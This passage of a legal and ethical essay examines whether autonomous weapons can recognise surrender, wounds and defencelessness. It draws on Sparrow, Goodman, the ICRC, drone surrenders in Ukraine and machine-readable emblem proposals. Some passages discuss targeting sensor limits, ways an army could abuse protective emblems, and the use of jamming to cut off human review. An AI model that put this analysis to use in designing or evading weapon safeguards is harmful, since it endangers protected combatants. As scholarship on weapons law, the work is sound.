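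Surrender is also harder to recognise when a machine operates alone, because it cannot take prisoners. If men surrender to it and no troops are nearby to collect them, Sparrow thinks they would be within their rights to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Footage of a sincere surrender could then look the same as footage of a false one, with the men raising their hands, the machine leaving, and the men later fighting again.

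An army has one reason to program its machines to accept apparent surrenders more readily than its soldiers do. A soldier who accepts a false surrender may be shot, but if a drone accepts one, the army loses only the chance to strike or, at worst, the drone. The fighters it spares may still kill somebody the next day, but that risk is easier to bear than an ambush.

### Seeing the gesture

Sparrow saw no reason in principle why a machine could not recognise surrender, since people can, but he expected the task to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. His first reason was the state of computer vision. In 2015 it could not reliably identify objects in real time from a moving platform in natural light, and smoke and fog make this even harder on a battlefield. He thought software could still manage some military tasks, such as labelling as an enemy soldier any human-sized heat signature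 within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To recognise surrender, however, it must also detect whether people have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up.

In his example, a soldier who drops his rifle at his feet and raises his hands still matches the profile, because he is within half a metre of a firearm.

Much of the first half of this argument is now out of date. Multimodal models, which process images and text together, can describe what people in a clear photograph are doing, including whether their hands are up and where the rifle is. Recognition on the battlefield has improved too. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the range of target-recognition software on Ukrainian drones has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre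 in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

Those ranges are for identifying equipment and other objects, and recognising a gesture takes much more detail. Suppose a drone's camera produces a picture 1,920 pixels wide with a 40-degree field of view. At 1 kilometre, the picture covers a strip about 730 metres wide, so each pixel covers about 38 centimetres. A seven-metre tank is then about 18 pixels long, and a raised arm is about two. A tenfold zoom would make the arm about 18 pixels long too, but the picture would cover only 73 metres. The drone could also fly closer. At night it may have to rely on a thermal camera, which records heat and not colour, so a white flag looks much like any other piece of cloth.

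No army or company appears to have published figures for how often its software recognises surrender. The closest public work is on gestures that people make to friendly machines. In one student project for military search-and-rescue robots, a system built on a vision-language model distinguished seven upper-body gestures with around 80 percent accuracy, in trials where the people gesturing were cooperating and not under fire.

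Better scores can be misleading. Varga (2026) re-examined a gesture-recognition system for drones whose developers, Liu and Szirányi, had reported near-perfect accuracy. They had assigned individual video frames at random to training or testing, so the same people appeared in both sets, often in almost identical frames. A system can score well on such a test by memorising how particular people look, so the result does not show how it would perform on people it has never seen, such as enemy soldiers.

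A convincing test of surrender recognition would use people who were not in the training data, in dirty uniforms, filmed from above and at night. It would include men with one injured arm, and men climbing out of a trench or throwing a grenade, which can briefly look like surrender. It would also count missed surrenders separately from false alarms, because a missed surrender can lead to the death of someone the law protects.

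It is also not settled how reliably a machine would have to recognise surrender. Sparrow sets out three standards: what soldiers achieve in the field, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near-perfection. He does not choose between them. The first is the lowest, but to apply it an army would need to know how often its own soldiers miss a surrender, and hardly anyone collects that figure.

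### Reading the intention

Sparrow's second reason was that the signals for surrender depend on context, differing between countries and kinds of unit. A tank crew typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and sits on top of the vehicle or stands beside it. A submarine may surface with a white flag while its crew comes out on deck. Sparrow finds no widely agreed signal for aircraft, although Buchan quotes the official commentary on the Protocol as recommending that the crew waggle the wings while opening the cockpit. Sparrow argues that because the signals vary so much, recognising surrender ultimately means recognising an intention.

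Sparrow identifies three intentions in surrender. The soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control, he intends the enemy to see this, and he intends to make it so plain that failing to see it would be negligent or unreasonable. The third intention matters because surrender resembles a promise, in that giving the signal under the right conditions is itself the act. The signal changes the soldier from a lawful target into a protected person. People are very good at inferring such intentions from behaviour, which Sparrow attributes to millennia of primate evolution, and he expected machines to have great trouble coming close.

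Recognising surrender is probably easier in law than it sounds, because the attacker has to recognise only what the soldier expresses, not what he privately intends. A soldier who raises his hands while planning to escape that night is protected until he tries. The test is how a reasonable observer would interpret his conduct, as it is when deciding whether a civilian is participating in hostilities.

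The meaning of raised hands depends on the setting. *FR-GESTURE* (2026), a dataset for training robots that assist firefighters and other rescuers, assigns commands to 12 gestures. Raised hands mean "I need help", and pointing to the head with both hands means "Come to me". A robot trained on this data would interpret a surrendering soldier's raised hands as a request for help. These labels suit rescue work, but in battle the robot would make the same mistake even with a better camera.

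Current multimodal models are much better suited to recognising surrender than anything available in 2015. An operator can tell such a model in one sentence that the people in view are enemy infantry and that a drone has just ordered them to surrender, and the model can interpret their raised hands accordingly. It can also read a message on a piece of cardboard or transcribe a shout in Russian. These abilities answer much of Sparrow's objection, but the strongest models run in data centres, and a drone whose communications are jammed can use only a model that fits on board.

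The third intention is still a problem, but for a different reason. To make his surrender unmistakable, a soldier has to imagine how it looks to the other side. He can do that when the enemy is another soldier, because both are human and have probably seen people surrender in the same films. But he doesn't know which movements a classifier has learned to associate with surrender, or whether the weapon overhead has such a classifier at all. He may do everything that would convince a human enemy and still not be recognised as surrendering.

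### Surrendering to drones and robots

Soldiers surrendered to unmanned aircraft long before these models existed. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Failaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloth at a Pioneer, a small reconnaissance drone from the American battleship *Wisconsin*. They had learned that shelling usually followed when the drone appeared. The ship's crew saw them on the video feed, and Marines took the garrison prisoner after the ceasefire.

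In Iraq in 2007, by contrast, the crew of an American Apache helicopter fired on a truck, then radioed that the two insurgents in it had got out and wanted to surrender. Headquarters replied, according to military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010: "Lawyer states they cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets." The crew attacked again and eventually killed both men. Buchan cites a scholar named Roberts, who called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". According to Roberts, people on the ground can surrender to an aircraft, but they have to do so clearly and unequivocally.

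Buchan points out that the rule requires an army to stop attacking people who surrender, but not to detain them. It therefore applies even when a helicopter crew cannot easily take prisoners, which may have been the lawyer's concern. The crew had plainly recognised that the men wanted to surrender.

After a well-known case in 2022, surrender to drones in Ukraine became so common that a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live" used drones to organise it, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*. A Russian soldier could make an appointment by text message, leave the front line, wait for a Ukrainian drone and follow it with his hands in the air. Ukraine's armed forces published video instructions. According to DroneXL (2024), Ukrainian forces use loudspeakers and microphones on some drones to invite Russians to surrender and then guide them in.

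Channel 24's *They Flew Up to the Positions and Ordered Them to Lay Down Their Weapons* (2026) reported that three Russians near Pokrovsk followed a loudspeaker drone to Ukrainian positions in July 2026, after a two-day operation. Russian forces use drones in the same way. *Drone Helped Ukrainian Soldier Reach Russian Positions to Surrender* (2026), from the state news agency RIA Novosti, describes a Ukrainian on the Dnipropetrovsk front whom a Russian drone led into captivity in June 2026.

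In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade attacked fortified positions in the Kharkiv region with drones and robots carrying explosives. According to the brigade's account, carried by RBC-Ukraine, the surviving Russians announced their surrender as another robot approached a ruined dugout, to avoid being blown up, and drones led them to Ukrainian lines. Infantry moved in only afterwards.

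The following January, near Lyman, three Russians surrendered to the Droid TW-7.62, a robot armed with a machine gun. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* reports that they came up to it one by one, took off their gear and lay down on the ground. It calls the robot autonomous, but Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* describes it as remotely operated, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes it as remotely piloted. The robot has software for identifying targets, which may explain the confusion, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the software decided the men had surrendered.

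Sometimes the robot played a smaller part than the headlines suggest. In Channel 24's *They Shouted So Loudly It Could Be Heard Far Away* (2026), a platoon commander with the call sign "Viter" describes another capture that winter. A Ukrainian scouting party came under fire, lost a man and pulled back. Bombers, small attack drones and a robot with a heavy machine gun then attacked the Russians for five to seven minutes. Afterwards, four or five Russians shouted loudly that they wanted to surrender. Scouts were close enough to talk to them, so people heard the surrender directly.

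The largest case is even weaker evidence. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes robots dropped behind Russian lines and armoured carriers packed with explosives. A Ukrainian officer told NV that the Russians had been encircled without adequate supplies (*Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water*, 2026). Hunger and encirclement have long made soldiers surrender, and the robots were remote-controlled.

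Nearly all of these accounts come from a brigade, a manufacturer or a government with an interest in promoting itself or its products. Their promotional videos are unlikely to include attempts to surrender that ended in a strike, so the cases cannot show how often surrender to a drone succeeds. They do show that it can work when a person is watching and can respond. The operator can wait, fly closer, or use the loudspeaker to tell a man to put down what he is holding, which gives him a chance to clarify an unclear signal.

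### Signals that a machine could read

A fully autonomous weapon would need a replacement for that exchange. The simplest is an agreed gesture, along the lines of the Ukrainian instructions. It would cost almost nothing, but only soldiers who had heard of it could use it, and commanders who want their men to keep fighting have little reason to teach it. Soldiers who didn't know it would still raise their hands, so the software would also have to recognise the older signals.

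Sparrow considers an electronic beacon that broadcasts a surrender signal on an internationally agreed frequency. He finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. It is a stretch to imagine every infantry soldier carrying one, and he thinks it wildly implausible that militias and insurgents would. The beacon also solves the recognition problem only if it becomes the sole valid way to surrender to such a weapon. A soldier who had lost his beacon, or whose battery was flat, could then remain a target even with his hands up. Sparrow thinks it is contestable whether that would be acceptable, given the ban on denying quarter.

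Another proposal, in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021), is software that would recognise protected symbols, beacons and basic signs of surrender. The paper demonstrates a standard algorithm finding the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This was the easy part of the problem, because a red cross is a fixed symbol painted to be visible.

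*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine-readable emblem in more detail. A hospital would transmit a radar signal. An approaching weapon would use that signal and its own GPS position to calculate the transmitter's location, then check the location against a database of protected sites. It would then send a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. If the tag replied, the weapon would break off the attack. Digital certificates, like those browsers use to verify websites, would show that the emblem was genuine, and a central authority such as the ICRC could revoke them in cases of abuse.

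A certificate might well work for a hospital, which stays in one place and can apply in advance, but it would not help a soldier who decides to surrender this minute. For people on the move, Hinck and colleagues suggest putting a radio tag on every portable weapon in the world instead. The attacking system would look for tags and treat anyone without one as protected. This fits the presumption of civilian status, and a soldier could surrender by walking away from his rifle. But every manufacturer would have to take part, and all existing rifles would have to be retrofitted. Armies would also have a strong reason to remove the tags, because their soldiers would then be harder to find and autonomous weapons would treat them as protected.

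They also suggest training software to recognise surrendering people from their posture, using the many combat videos already online. They report no test results for this or for the emblem. They acknowledge that an army could abuse both measures. It could fit the emblem to an ammunition store, and outsiders would have trouble documenting this because nobody can photograph a radio signal. It could also jam a hospital's transmitter, or switch off the recognition software in its own weapons and blame a malfunction.

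### Holding fire and asking a person

The remaining option is to have the weapon hold fire whenever a person may be surrendering and refer the case to a human. Nardacci (2026), in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, argues for this on behalf of an advocacy group, the Human Flag Association. In one of his hypothetical cases, a drone's software has no category for surrender. It labels a man with raised hands "still present in threat zone", and the operator relies on the label and authorises the strike. A "possible surrender" flag would at least give the operator a reason to look again.

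Sparrow raises two difficulties with having the weapon request a person's permission to strike. If it requests permission only when its software detects a possible surrender, it will not do so for surrenders the software misses. If it must request permission before every strike, it cannot operate when the enemy jams its communications or when events move too fast for a person to respond. Those two situations are among the main reasons for building autonomous weapons, and a weapon that needs permission for every strike is not autonomous under the usual definition.

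Nardacci also argues that surrender recognition has to be built into the machine because defensive guns such as Phalanx detect a threat and respond within seconds, which leaves little time for human judgment. But Phalanx shoots at missiles, which cannot surrender, whereas a drone circling above a man on foot can usually wait ten seconds for a human to answer. Jamming is a more serious obstacle to consulting a human. If the drone cannot contact anyone, holding fire by default would spare the man, but it would also allow the enemy to protect its troops by jamming the drone. An army that expected this would be tempted to change the default.

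Sparrow prefers to limit where such weapons operate. Software could plausibly recognise a reversed turret with the crew sitting on top, or the flags and lights that warships use to signal surrender, and at sea there are often few civilians to mistake for the enemy. He also thinks recognition matters less when a weapon strikes soon after a person has checked the target. He considers infantry and irregular fighters in cities and jungles the hardest case, because visibility is worst there and the signals depend most on context.

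## Can a machine tell that someone is wounded or defenceless?

Software can probably detect some injuries, but an injury does not by itself protect a soldier. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a person who has not surrendered is still *hors de combat* if he is "in the power of an adverse Party", or if he is unconscious or so badly wounded or sick that he cannot defend himself. The same conditions apply as for surrender. A camera can detect signs of incapacity, but most of them are ambiguous. Whether a man is in the enemy's power depends on the enemy as much as on him, and lawyers disagree about how far that protection extends beyond actual capture.

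### Incapacity, not injury

The ICRC's 1987 commentary, quoted by the online legal resource Case Matrix Network, says that the duty to spare a wounded soldier arises because he cannot defend himself, not because he is wounded. Soldiers may attack a wounded man who is firing or preparing to fire, however severe his wounds.

Even a perfect injury detector could not reliably tell whether a soldier may lawfully be attacked. A soldier who keeps firing after a shell breaks his leg is a lawful target. If he passes out from loss of blood, he becomes *hors de combat* and may not be attacked, but if he wakes and aims his rifle, he is a lawful target again. A man beside him whom the blast knocked unconscious without leaving a mark is also protected while he is unconscious. The detector would spare the first man while he was shooting and register no injury in the second.

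The first man's status is less clear if he stays conscious but stops firing, with the rifle still in reach. Under the commentary's test, he has no protection on this ground because he can still defend himself. But Michael Cottier, a legal scholar whom the Case Matrix Network also quotes, writes that wounded and sick combatants gain protected status under the Geneva Conventions immediately, unless they continue fighting. Cottier's version would seem to protect the man from the moment he stops. It would also be easier to program, because it depends on what he is doing rather than what he could still do. The software would still have to distinguish a man who has given up from one who has paused to reload.

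### What the sensors would see

The ICRC points out that a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of unbearable pain, or move towards the enemy line to surrender and get medical care. Able-bodied soldiers do things that look much the same.

Lying still is the obvious example, since snipers do it for hours and anyone who hears a drone may do it for a few minutes. Even when a man really is unaware of the weapon above him, he may only be asleep. A soldier asleep in his barracks is a lawful target and an unconscious one is not, although from the air they may be indistinguishable. (The commentary does extend protection to an unarmed soldier whom the enemy surprises in his sleep. It presumably has in mind soldiers standing over his bed, who could simply take him prisoner.)

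A crawling soldier may be badly wounded and trying to reach help, or may be unhurt and staying low under fire, as armies teach recruits to do. Software might detect a trailing leg, which is evidence of a wound, but the soldier may still be able to fight and could be crawling towards a machine gun. A soldier waving an arm in pain can look like one signalling to other troops or throwing a grenade.

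A thermal camera can record the drop in skin temperature that occurs when a person bleeds heavily and the body diverts blood to the vital organs. Heat seems more promising because a soldier cannot easily fake it, but cold weather and wet clothes also cool the skin, and an insulating cloak can hide a healthy soldier's heat. A fresh corpse stays warm for hours, so the camera may not even distinguish the wounded from the dead.

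A machine can be wrong if it judges whether someone is defenceless by whether he has a rifle. A man who has put down his rifle may still have a pistol or a grenade, or may have put it down to carry ammunition. An unconscious soldier may have his rifle slung across his chest. He still matches Sparrow's heat-and-firearm profile, and unlike a surrendering soldier he cannot do anything to change that.

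These signs are more useful in combination and over time. If a drone's camera records a blast throwing a man to the ground, and he does not react when a second shell lands nearby, current software might well infer, as a person would, that he is unconscious. A weapon that arrives after both explosions has only the image of a man on the ground. A human soldier arriving then would have the same difficulty, but could perhaps shout to him or go over and check.

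A person's surroundings can also show that they are defenceless when their body does not. The commentary treats shipwrecked people as incapacitated as long as they refrain from hostile acts, and survivors clinging to wreckage in mid-ocean are fairly easy to recognise. In March 1944, the German submarine U-852 sank the Greek steamship *Peleus* in the Atlantic and then fired on survivors who had reached rafts and wreckage, even though the crew recognised them as shipwrecked. Software might identify shipwrecked people reasonably well, at least if its designers had given it a category for shipwreck.

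### People under parachutes

Article 42 of the Protocol forbids attacks on a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress during the descent. The commentary compares him at that stage to a man who has lost consciousness and assumes that he intends to surrender, so he does not have to signal it. After landing, he must be given a chance to surrender before he is attacked, unless he is plainly engaging in a hostile act. Article 42 expressly excludes airborne troops, whom the enemy may shoot in the air.

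A pilot and a paratrooper look much alike under their canopies. They differ in why they jumped, and the aircraft is usually the best evidence of that. One parachute near a burning jet almost certainly belongs to its pilot, while fifty in a line behind an undamaged transport plane almost certainly belong to attacking troops. An air-defence system that has tracked the aircraft could distinguish them in the same way, but a loitering munition that arrives two minutes later may detect a parachute and no aircraft.

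Some cases would remain difficult even with better information. Four commandos jumping at night from a small plane could look very much like a crew bailing out. If a missile hits a transport full of paratroopers and they all jump, they are airborne troops leaving an aircraft in distress. Read literally, Article 42 gives them no protection, but a paratrooper with burns may still be *hors de combat* under Article 41.

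### In the enemy's power

A prisoner is in the enemy's power on any reading, but interpretations differ on whether a person can be in the enemy's power before capture. Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, traces the treaty wording in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013). The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and the prisoner-of-war convention of 1929 referred to capture. The 1949 convention protected people who had "fallen into the power" of the enemy, and the Protocol changed this to "in the power". According to the official commentary, the change was meant to cover people whom the enemy has not yet apprehended.

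In an example that matters a good deal for machines, the commentary describes land forces that have an adversary at their mercy through "overwhelmingly superior firing power" and can make him stop fighting. It adds that a defenceless adversary is *hors de combat* even if he has not laid down his arms. Some armies forbid their soldiers to surrender, so a rule that covered only those who surrendered would not protect these soldiers.

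*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (Umbrello and Wood, 2021) takes this idea much further. Umbrello and Wood imagine a Coalition tank brigade in the 1991 Gulf War meeting an Iraqi platoon in empty desert. The Iraqis have rifles but no anti-tank weapons and, as far as the tank crews can tell, no radio. They are healthy and have not surrendered. Umbrello and Wood argue that they are nevertheless out of combat, because nothing they do can affect the tanks. The crews may drive on, disarm them or take them prisoner, but may not kill them. The Iraqis lose this protection if they refuse an order to throw down their rifles.

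One objection is that armies routinely and lawfully attack people who cannot hit back, for instance with artillery. Umbrello and Wood answer by distinguishing the defenceless from the powerless. If some Coalition infantry were beside the tanks, the Iraqis would be at least as outmatched as before, but they could now kill somebody. They would be defenceless but not powerless, so the tanks would be allowed to fire on them. Umbrello and Wood therefore propose reading "powerless" where the commentary has "defenceless".

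When the test is applied to autonomous weapons, the result depends on the weapon's armour and its mission. A lightly armoured drone will often meet soldiers who can shoot it down, and it may attack them, while a heavily armoured assault robot will more often meet soldiers who cannot harm it, and it must spare them. In another of their cases, an autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone, is on its way to strike an insurgent leader when it passes over a company of enemy fighters isolated in the hills. The fighters cannot harm it, so they are arguably *hors de combat*. If the same drone is protecting a team of Navy SEALs on the ground, the fighters are lawful targets because they can harm the team.

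While an army is clearing a city such as Mosul, enemy fighters who cannot harm its troops may still harm civilians, so they remain in combat. Once the army holds the city, many more people are arguably in its power, and control of a district can change from one day to the next. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single standard could work for all autonomous weapons, or even for one model, and that commanders must be able to change the targeting rules as the situation changes. They accept that software able to make such comparisons is not technically plausible at present, and their claim is about what the law would require of it.

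### Does the treaty go that far?

The treaty gives their argument some support. Whether a soldier is "in the power of" the enemy depends on both sides, so nobody can determine it by examining the soldier alone. The Iraqi platoon also doesn't count as incapacitated, because Article 41 requires incapacity to result from wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, and these men are fit.

But the commentary describes forces that can make an adversary stop fighting, which takes more than being immune to his bullets. Tanks that halt in front of the platoon and aim their guns at it probably have that kind of control, but a Reaper on its way somewhere else does not, because the company in the hills can leave once it has passed and ambush a convoy the next morning. Umbrello and Wood write in a note that people in a position to harm others may count as being in combat. If that includes people who could attack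 a convoy the next day, their own Reaper example fails unless the company is truly cut off.

Umbrello and Wood also consider a train carrying tanks and their crews towards a distant front. The train is a lawful target, although the crews are not yet fighting and may be unable to defend themselves. Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct response to this case, and say only that existing law is not fully coherent either, since it protects unconscious soldiers but not sleeping ones. They would protect the crews if every bridge to the front were down and would stay down, but few states would accept that. In 1991, American forces attacked retreating Iraqi troops who were at least as outmatched as anyone in these examples.

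The drafting history can be read either way. The ICRC's 1973 draft protected an enemy who "no longer has any means of defence". A few states objected to the phrase, and the final text replaced it with "in the power of an adverse Party". Goodman thinks the new wording was broad enough to include the old idea, and he cites later military manuals, such as a 1987 American naval handbook that requires attacks to stop once combatants are "no longer capable of resistance". Ian Henderson, another scholar, draws the opposite conclusion from the negotiations. In any case, the draft was about people who had run out of means to fight, which is very different from a platoon with loaded rifles.

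The relational part of the argument withstands these objections better than the wide protection does, and Umbrello and Wood themselves say that the Iraqis need not count as *hors de combat*. It is still a problem for a fixed target profile, because the software would need information on what both sides can do and where friendly troops and civilians are. If soldiers are lawful targets whenever they can destroy the machine in front of them, their test would also let an army make more soldiers lawful targets by building robots that are easier to destroy.

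### Capture or kill

Most lawyers would agree that a soldier may shoot an armed enemy who has not surrendered. They disagree about whether the soldier may still shoot when capturing the enemy would be just as easy. In one of Goodman's examples, a special forces unit finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned and shoots him in the head. In another, an enemy fighter with a handgun is stuck at the bottom of a well without food or a rope, and the soldiers above drop three grenades on him even though they are in no hurry.

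Goodman argues that the law forbids killing that is manifestly unnecessary. His main basis is the ban on superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering, now in Article 35 of the Protocol. He traces the ban to an 1868 declaration that the only legitimate object in war is to weaken the enemy's forces. He reasons that killing is unnecessary if capture would achieve this equally well without endangering the attackers. The ICRC took a similar position in its 2009 guidance, which surprised several experts it had consulted and drew fierce criticism.

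Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, replies that existing law imposes no duty to capture or wound instead of killing. But he would treat fighters whom the enemy has "effectively captured" as *hors de combat*, and he acknowledges that this would often lead to the same result as Goodman's rule. The commander in the shower seems a likely case. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013), in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, defend lethal force as a first resort against an identified enemy until he is *hors de combat*. In an exchange on Lawfare, they objected that Goodman relied on commentators rather than on what states had agreed. Goodman described the view that there is no duty to capture or wound instead of killing as ["mainstream"].

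A machine that puts no soldier at risk removes the most common reason for not attempting a capture. Corn and colleagues would still see no duty to capture, because they reject one even when capture would involve no meaningful risk. Schmitt's answer would presumably depend on how much control the machine has over the person. A robot blocking the only door of a cellar may have effectively captured whoever is inside, but a drone above a man at the edge of a wood has not, since he can run into the trees.

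Goodman's rule would apply more often, though less often than one might expect, because a drone cannot handcuff anyone and soldiers who have to cross a minefield to collect the prisoner are again at risk. Where a drone can lead him back to friendly lines, as drones have done in Ukraine, or a robot can guard the well until he gives up, the case for killing him is much weaker. An army might answer that it needs the robot elsewhere. Goodman leaves open whether that kind of inconvenience is enough to justify killing him, or whether the attacker must gain a definite military advantage.

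Whoever is right about capture, the absence of risk also affects what an attacker should have recognised under Article 41. In another passage quoted by the Case Matrix Network, Cottier says that an attacker must act on the information reasonably available to him at the time. A rifleman twenty metres from a man on the ground may have one second to decide whether the man is reaching for a grenade, but a drone can often circle for another minute and film him from a different side. A user who set the drone to fire at the first match will have difficulty arguing that nobody could have noticed the man was unconscious.

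## Is a weapon that cannot recognise surrender unlawful?

An autonomous weapon is not unlawful merely because it cannot recognise surrender. Artillery shells, bombs and torpedoes cannot recognise it either, and they are lawful weapons. If a shell kills soldiers who raised a white flag while it was in the air, the gunner has committed no crime. But a shell lands soon after someone aims it, whereas an autonomous weapon may find its own target hours after someone switches it on, and nobody may have looked at that target first. Critics and defenders of these weapons accept that a commander must judge the risk of attacking people who are surrendering before switching one on. They disagree about how small that risk has to be, and about whether a commander can keep it that small when the targets are people.

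### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

Some weapons are unlawful however carefully an army uses them, while a lawful weapon can still be used in an unlawful attack. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, accused Human Rights Watch of confusing unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

A weapon is *indiscriminate by nature* if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. The standard example of the second kind is a disease released among enemy soldiers, which will spread to civilians. An *indiscriminate attack* can be carried out with a lawful weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at cities in 1991. The Scud was too inaccurate to hit any particular military target in a city, so those attacks were unlawful. But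 Iraq could lawfully have fired it at troops in open desert, so the missile was not an unlawful weapon.

They apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. Even one that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert, or warships far from any shipping lane. They consider a weapon indiscriminate by nature only if, given its intended use, nobody could use it discriminately in any circumstances. The ICRC applies a stricter test, which requires that an army be able to use the weapon lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. It thinks some autonomous weapons would probably fail this test. Examples are weapons whose software keeps learning after activation, so that users cannot predict what they will strike, and complex swarms, which may behave in ways that nobody programmed.

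Neither test helps much with surrender. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I defines indiscriminate attacks as those that strike military objectives and civilians without distinction, and a surrendering soldier is not a civilian. His protection comes mainly from Article 41. A commander can avoid killing civilians by sending the weapon to a desert with no civilians, but this does not protect soldiers who want to surrender, because soldiers can surrender anywhere they are deployed.

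### The interval between launch and impact

Sparrow thinks the comparison with older weapons works for some autonomous weapons but not for others. An American Mk 48 torpedo fired at maximum range may run for up to forty minutes. If the enemy ship surrenders in that time, its destruction is a tragedy, but Sparrow does not consider it a war crime, provided the ship was a lawful target and had given no sign of surrendering when the torpedo was launched.

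Sparrow describes an autonomous weapon as being on a "tight leash" if it strikes quickly and chooses among a few targets that a person is already watching. Such a weapon does not need to recognise surrender, because the person can check for surrender before launching it. A weapon on a "long leash" travels or waits for a long time, or has a lot of freedom to choose its target. His example is an unmanned submarine that attacks any military ship it finds in a wide area. The person who launches it has little idea whether a particular ship will have surrendered by the time the submarine finds it.

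Some invented figures show how much the interval can matter. Suppose that a soldier is a lawful target at launch, and that he surrenders or is disabled at a constant rate of 2 percent per hour. The probability that this has happened after *t* hours is

1 − e^(−0.02*t*).

| Time from launch to strike | Chance that the soldier is now protected |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.01% |
| 30 minutes | 1% |
| 24 hours | 38% |

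The calculation assumes that nobody checks on the soldier after launch, that the weapon ignores any surrender, and that it is as likely to strike him after he becomes protected as before. It also assumes that he remains protected and stays where the weapon can find him. The constant rate of surrender and injury is unrealistic too, because both are much more likely during an assault than in quiet periods.

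Sparrow points out that the risk does not rise in proportion to time, because soldiers who surrender are usually taken off the battlefield into custody. The figures can allow for this. If collecting a soldier who has surrendered or been disabled takes two hours on average, only about 4 percent of the soldiers still in the area after 24 hours are protected. If it takes twelve hours, perhaps because drones make the ground too dangerous for medics, the share is about 20 percent. A long interval is therefore most dangerous where nobody can reach the wounded.

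Sparrow argues that if launching a weapon counts as attacking everything it might strike, the chance of attacking somebody who has surrendered grows with the number of possible targets, however good the weapon is at recognising surrender. At the invented rate, if soldiers surrender or are disabled independently of one another, the chance that at least one in a platoon of 30 will become protected within half an hour is about 26 percent. Soldiers in the same trench often surrender together, so the real figure would probably be lower.

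How much risk is acceptable remains unsettled. Sparrow considers the view that a commander may launch the weapon if the risk is below some reasonable threshold and the commander takes responsibility for the result. He objects that an attacker may owe precautions to the particular person whose life is at stake. When a weapon operates with little human oversight, nobody has assessed whether that person has surrendered, and a low average risk would not show that anyone had taken precautions for them.

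The law on mines does not settle the question. A Hague convention of 1907 prohibits free-floating contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour. But tethered naval mines and anti-tank mines can stay active much longer, and they remain lawful even though they cannot recognise surrender. Sparrow, who addresses the ethics and leaves the law to others, is undecided about weapons that may strike long after their release. He can imagine the risk of attacking people who have surrendered being low enough to accept, but his intuition is still that nobody should release a weapon that could destroy a ship months later even if its crew had surrendered.

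### Every possible strike

The ICRC gives commanders much less discretion, since it expects them to answer at activation for "any and all possible strikes". Suppose a commander sets a weapon to attack a type of enemy troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it too. The ICRC considers such an attack indiscriminate from the start, even if the weapon hits only troop carriers. It takes the same view if the commander does not know what else might trigger the weapon.

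The user must therefore understand the weapon in some detail, including how its sensors perform at night or in bad weather and how the enemy might deceive it. The ICRC compares this with laser-guided bombs, whose users already have to know that a smoke screen can interfere with the laser.

The ICRC also argues that the user can make this judgment only about targets whose legal status will probably stay the same until the strike. Tanks and warships meet that condition much better than soldiers do, so the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. This is one of its main reasons for proposing to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

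Almost no weapon could meet the standard of "any and all possible strikes" if it were read literally. A tank crew, for example, might surrender in the last few seconds of an anti-tank missile's flight. The ICRC presumably does not mean to outlaw the missile, since it requires the user to account only for changes that are "reasonably foreseeable". But this qualification does not help a commander who sends a weapon to hunt infantry for a whole day, because the commander can foresee that some of them will be wounded or surrender in that time.

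### Denial of quarter

Article 40 of the Protocol prohibits denial of quarter, which means ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or conducting hostilities on this basis. The ICRC argues that an army may break this rule by using anti-personnel autonomous weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity and refrain from attacking. It considers this most likely when an army uses them in swarms or otherwise on a large scale.

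Suppose an army sends 50 such drones against a trench held by 20 soldiers. The first few drones kill some of the soldiers and wound others, and the other soldiers throw down their rifles. The remaining drones still treat all the survivors as targets and strike them one by one. Nobody has ordered the army to take no prisoners, but the result is much the same as if someone had, and anyone who understood the drones could have predicted it.

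An artillery barrage can also kill everyone in a trench without being a denial of quarter. Unlike the swarm, though, the gunners can stop, and if the infantry following the barrage finds five men alive with their hands up, it must take them prisoner. The swarm searches for those men and strikes them because they are still alive.

Intention is a harder problem for the ICRC's argument, because the officer who launches the swarm may sincerely wish that it could recognise surrender. Sparrow thinks the answer depends on whether the rule obliges soldiers to safeguard the enemy's opportunity to surrender, or only forbids them to deny it intentionally. Attackers generally have no duty to offer that opportunity before they open fire, which counts against the broader reading. But Article 40 forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there shall be no survivors, as well as ordering it. A commander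 who launches a swarm knowing that it will keep striking until nobody is left comes very close to doing that. The ICRC's argument is fairly strong for a persistent swarm but much weaker for a single drone that strikes once. The ICRC itself says only that such use "may" violate the rule, depending on the circumstances.

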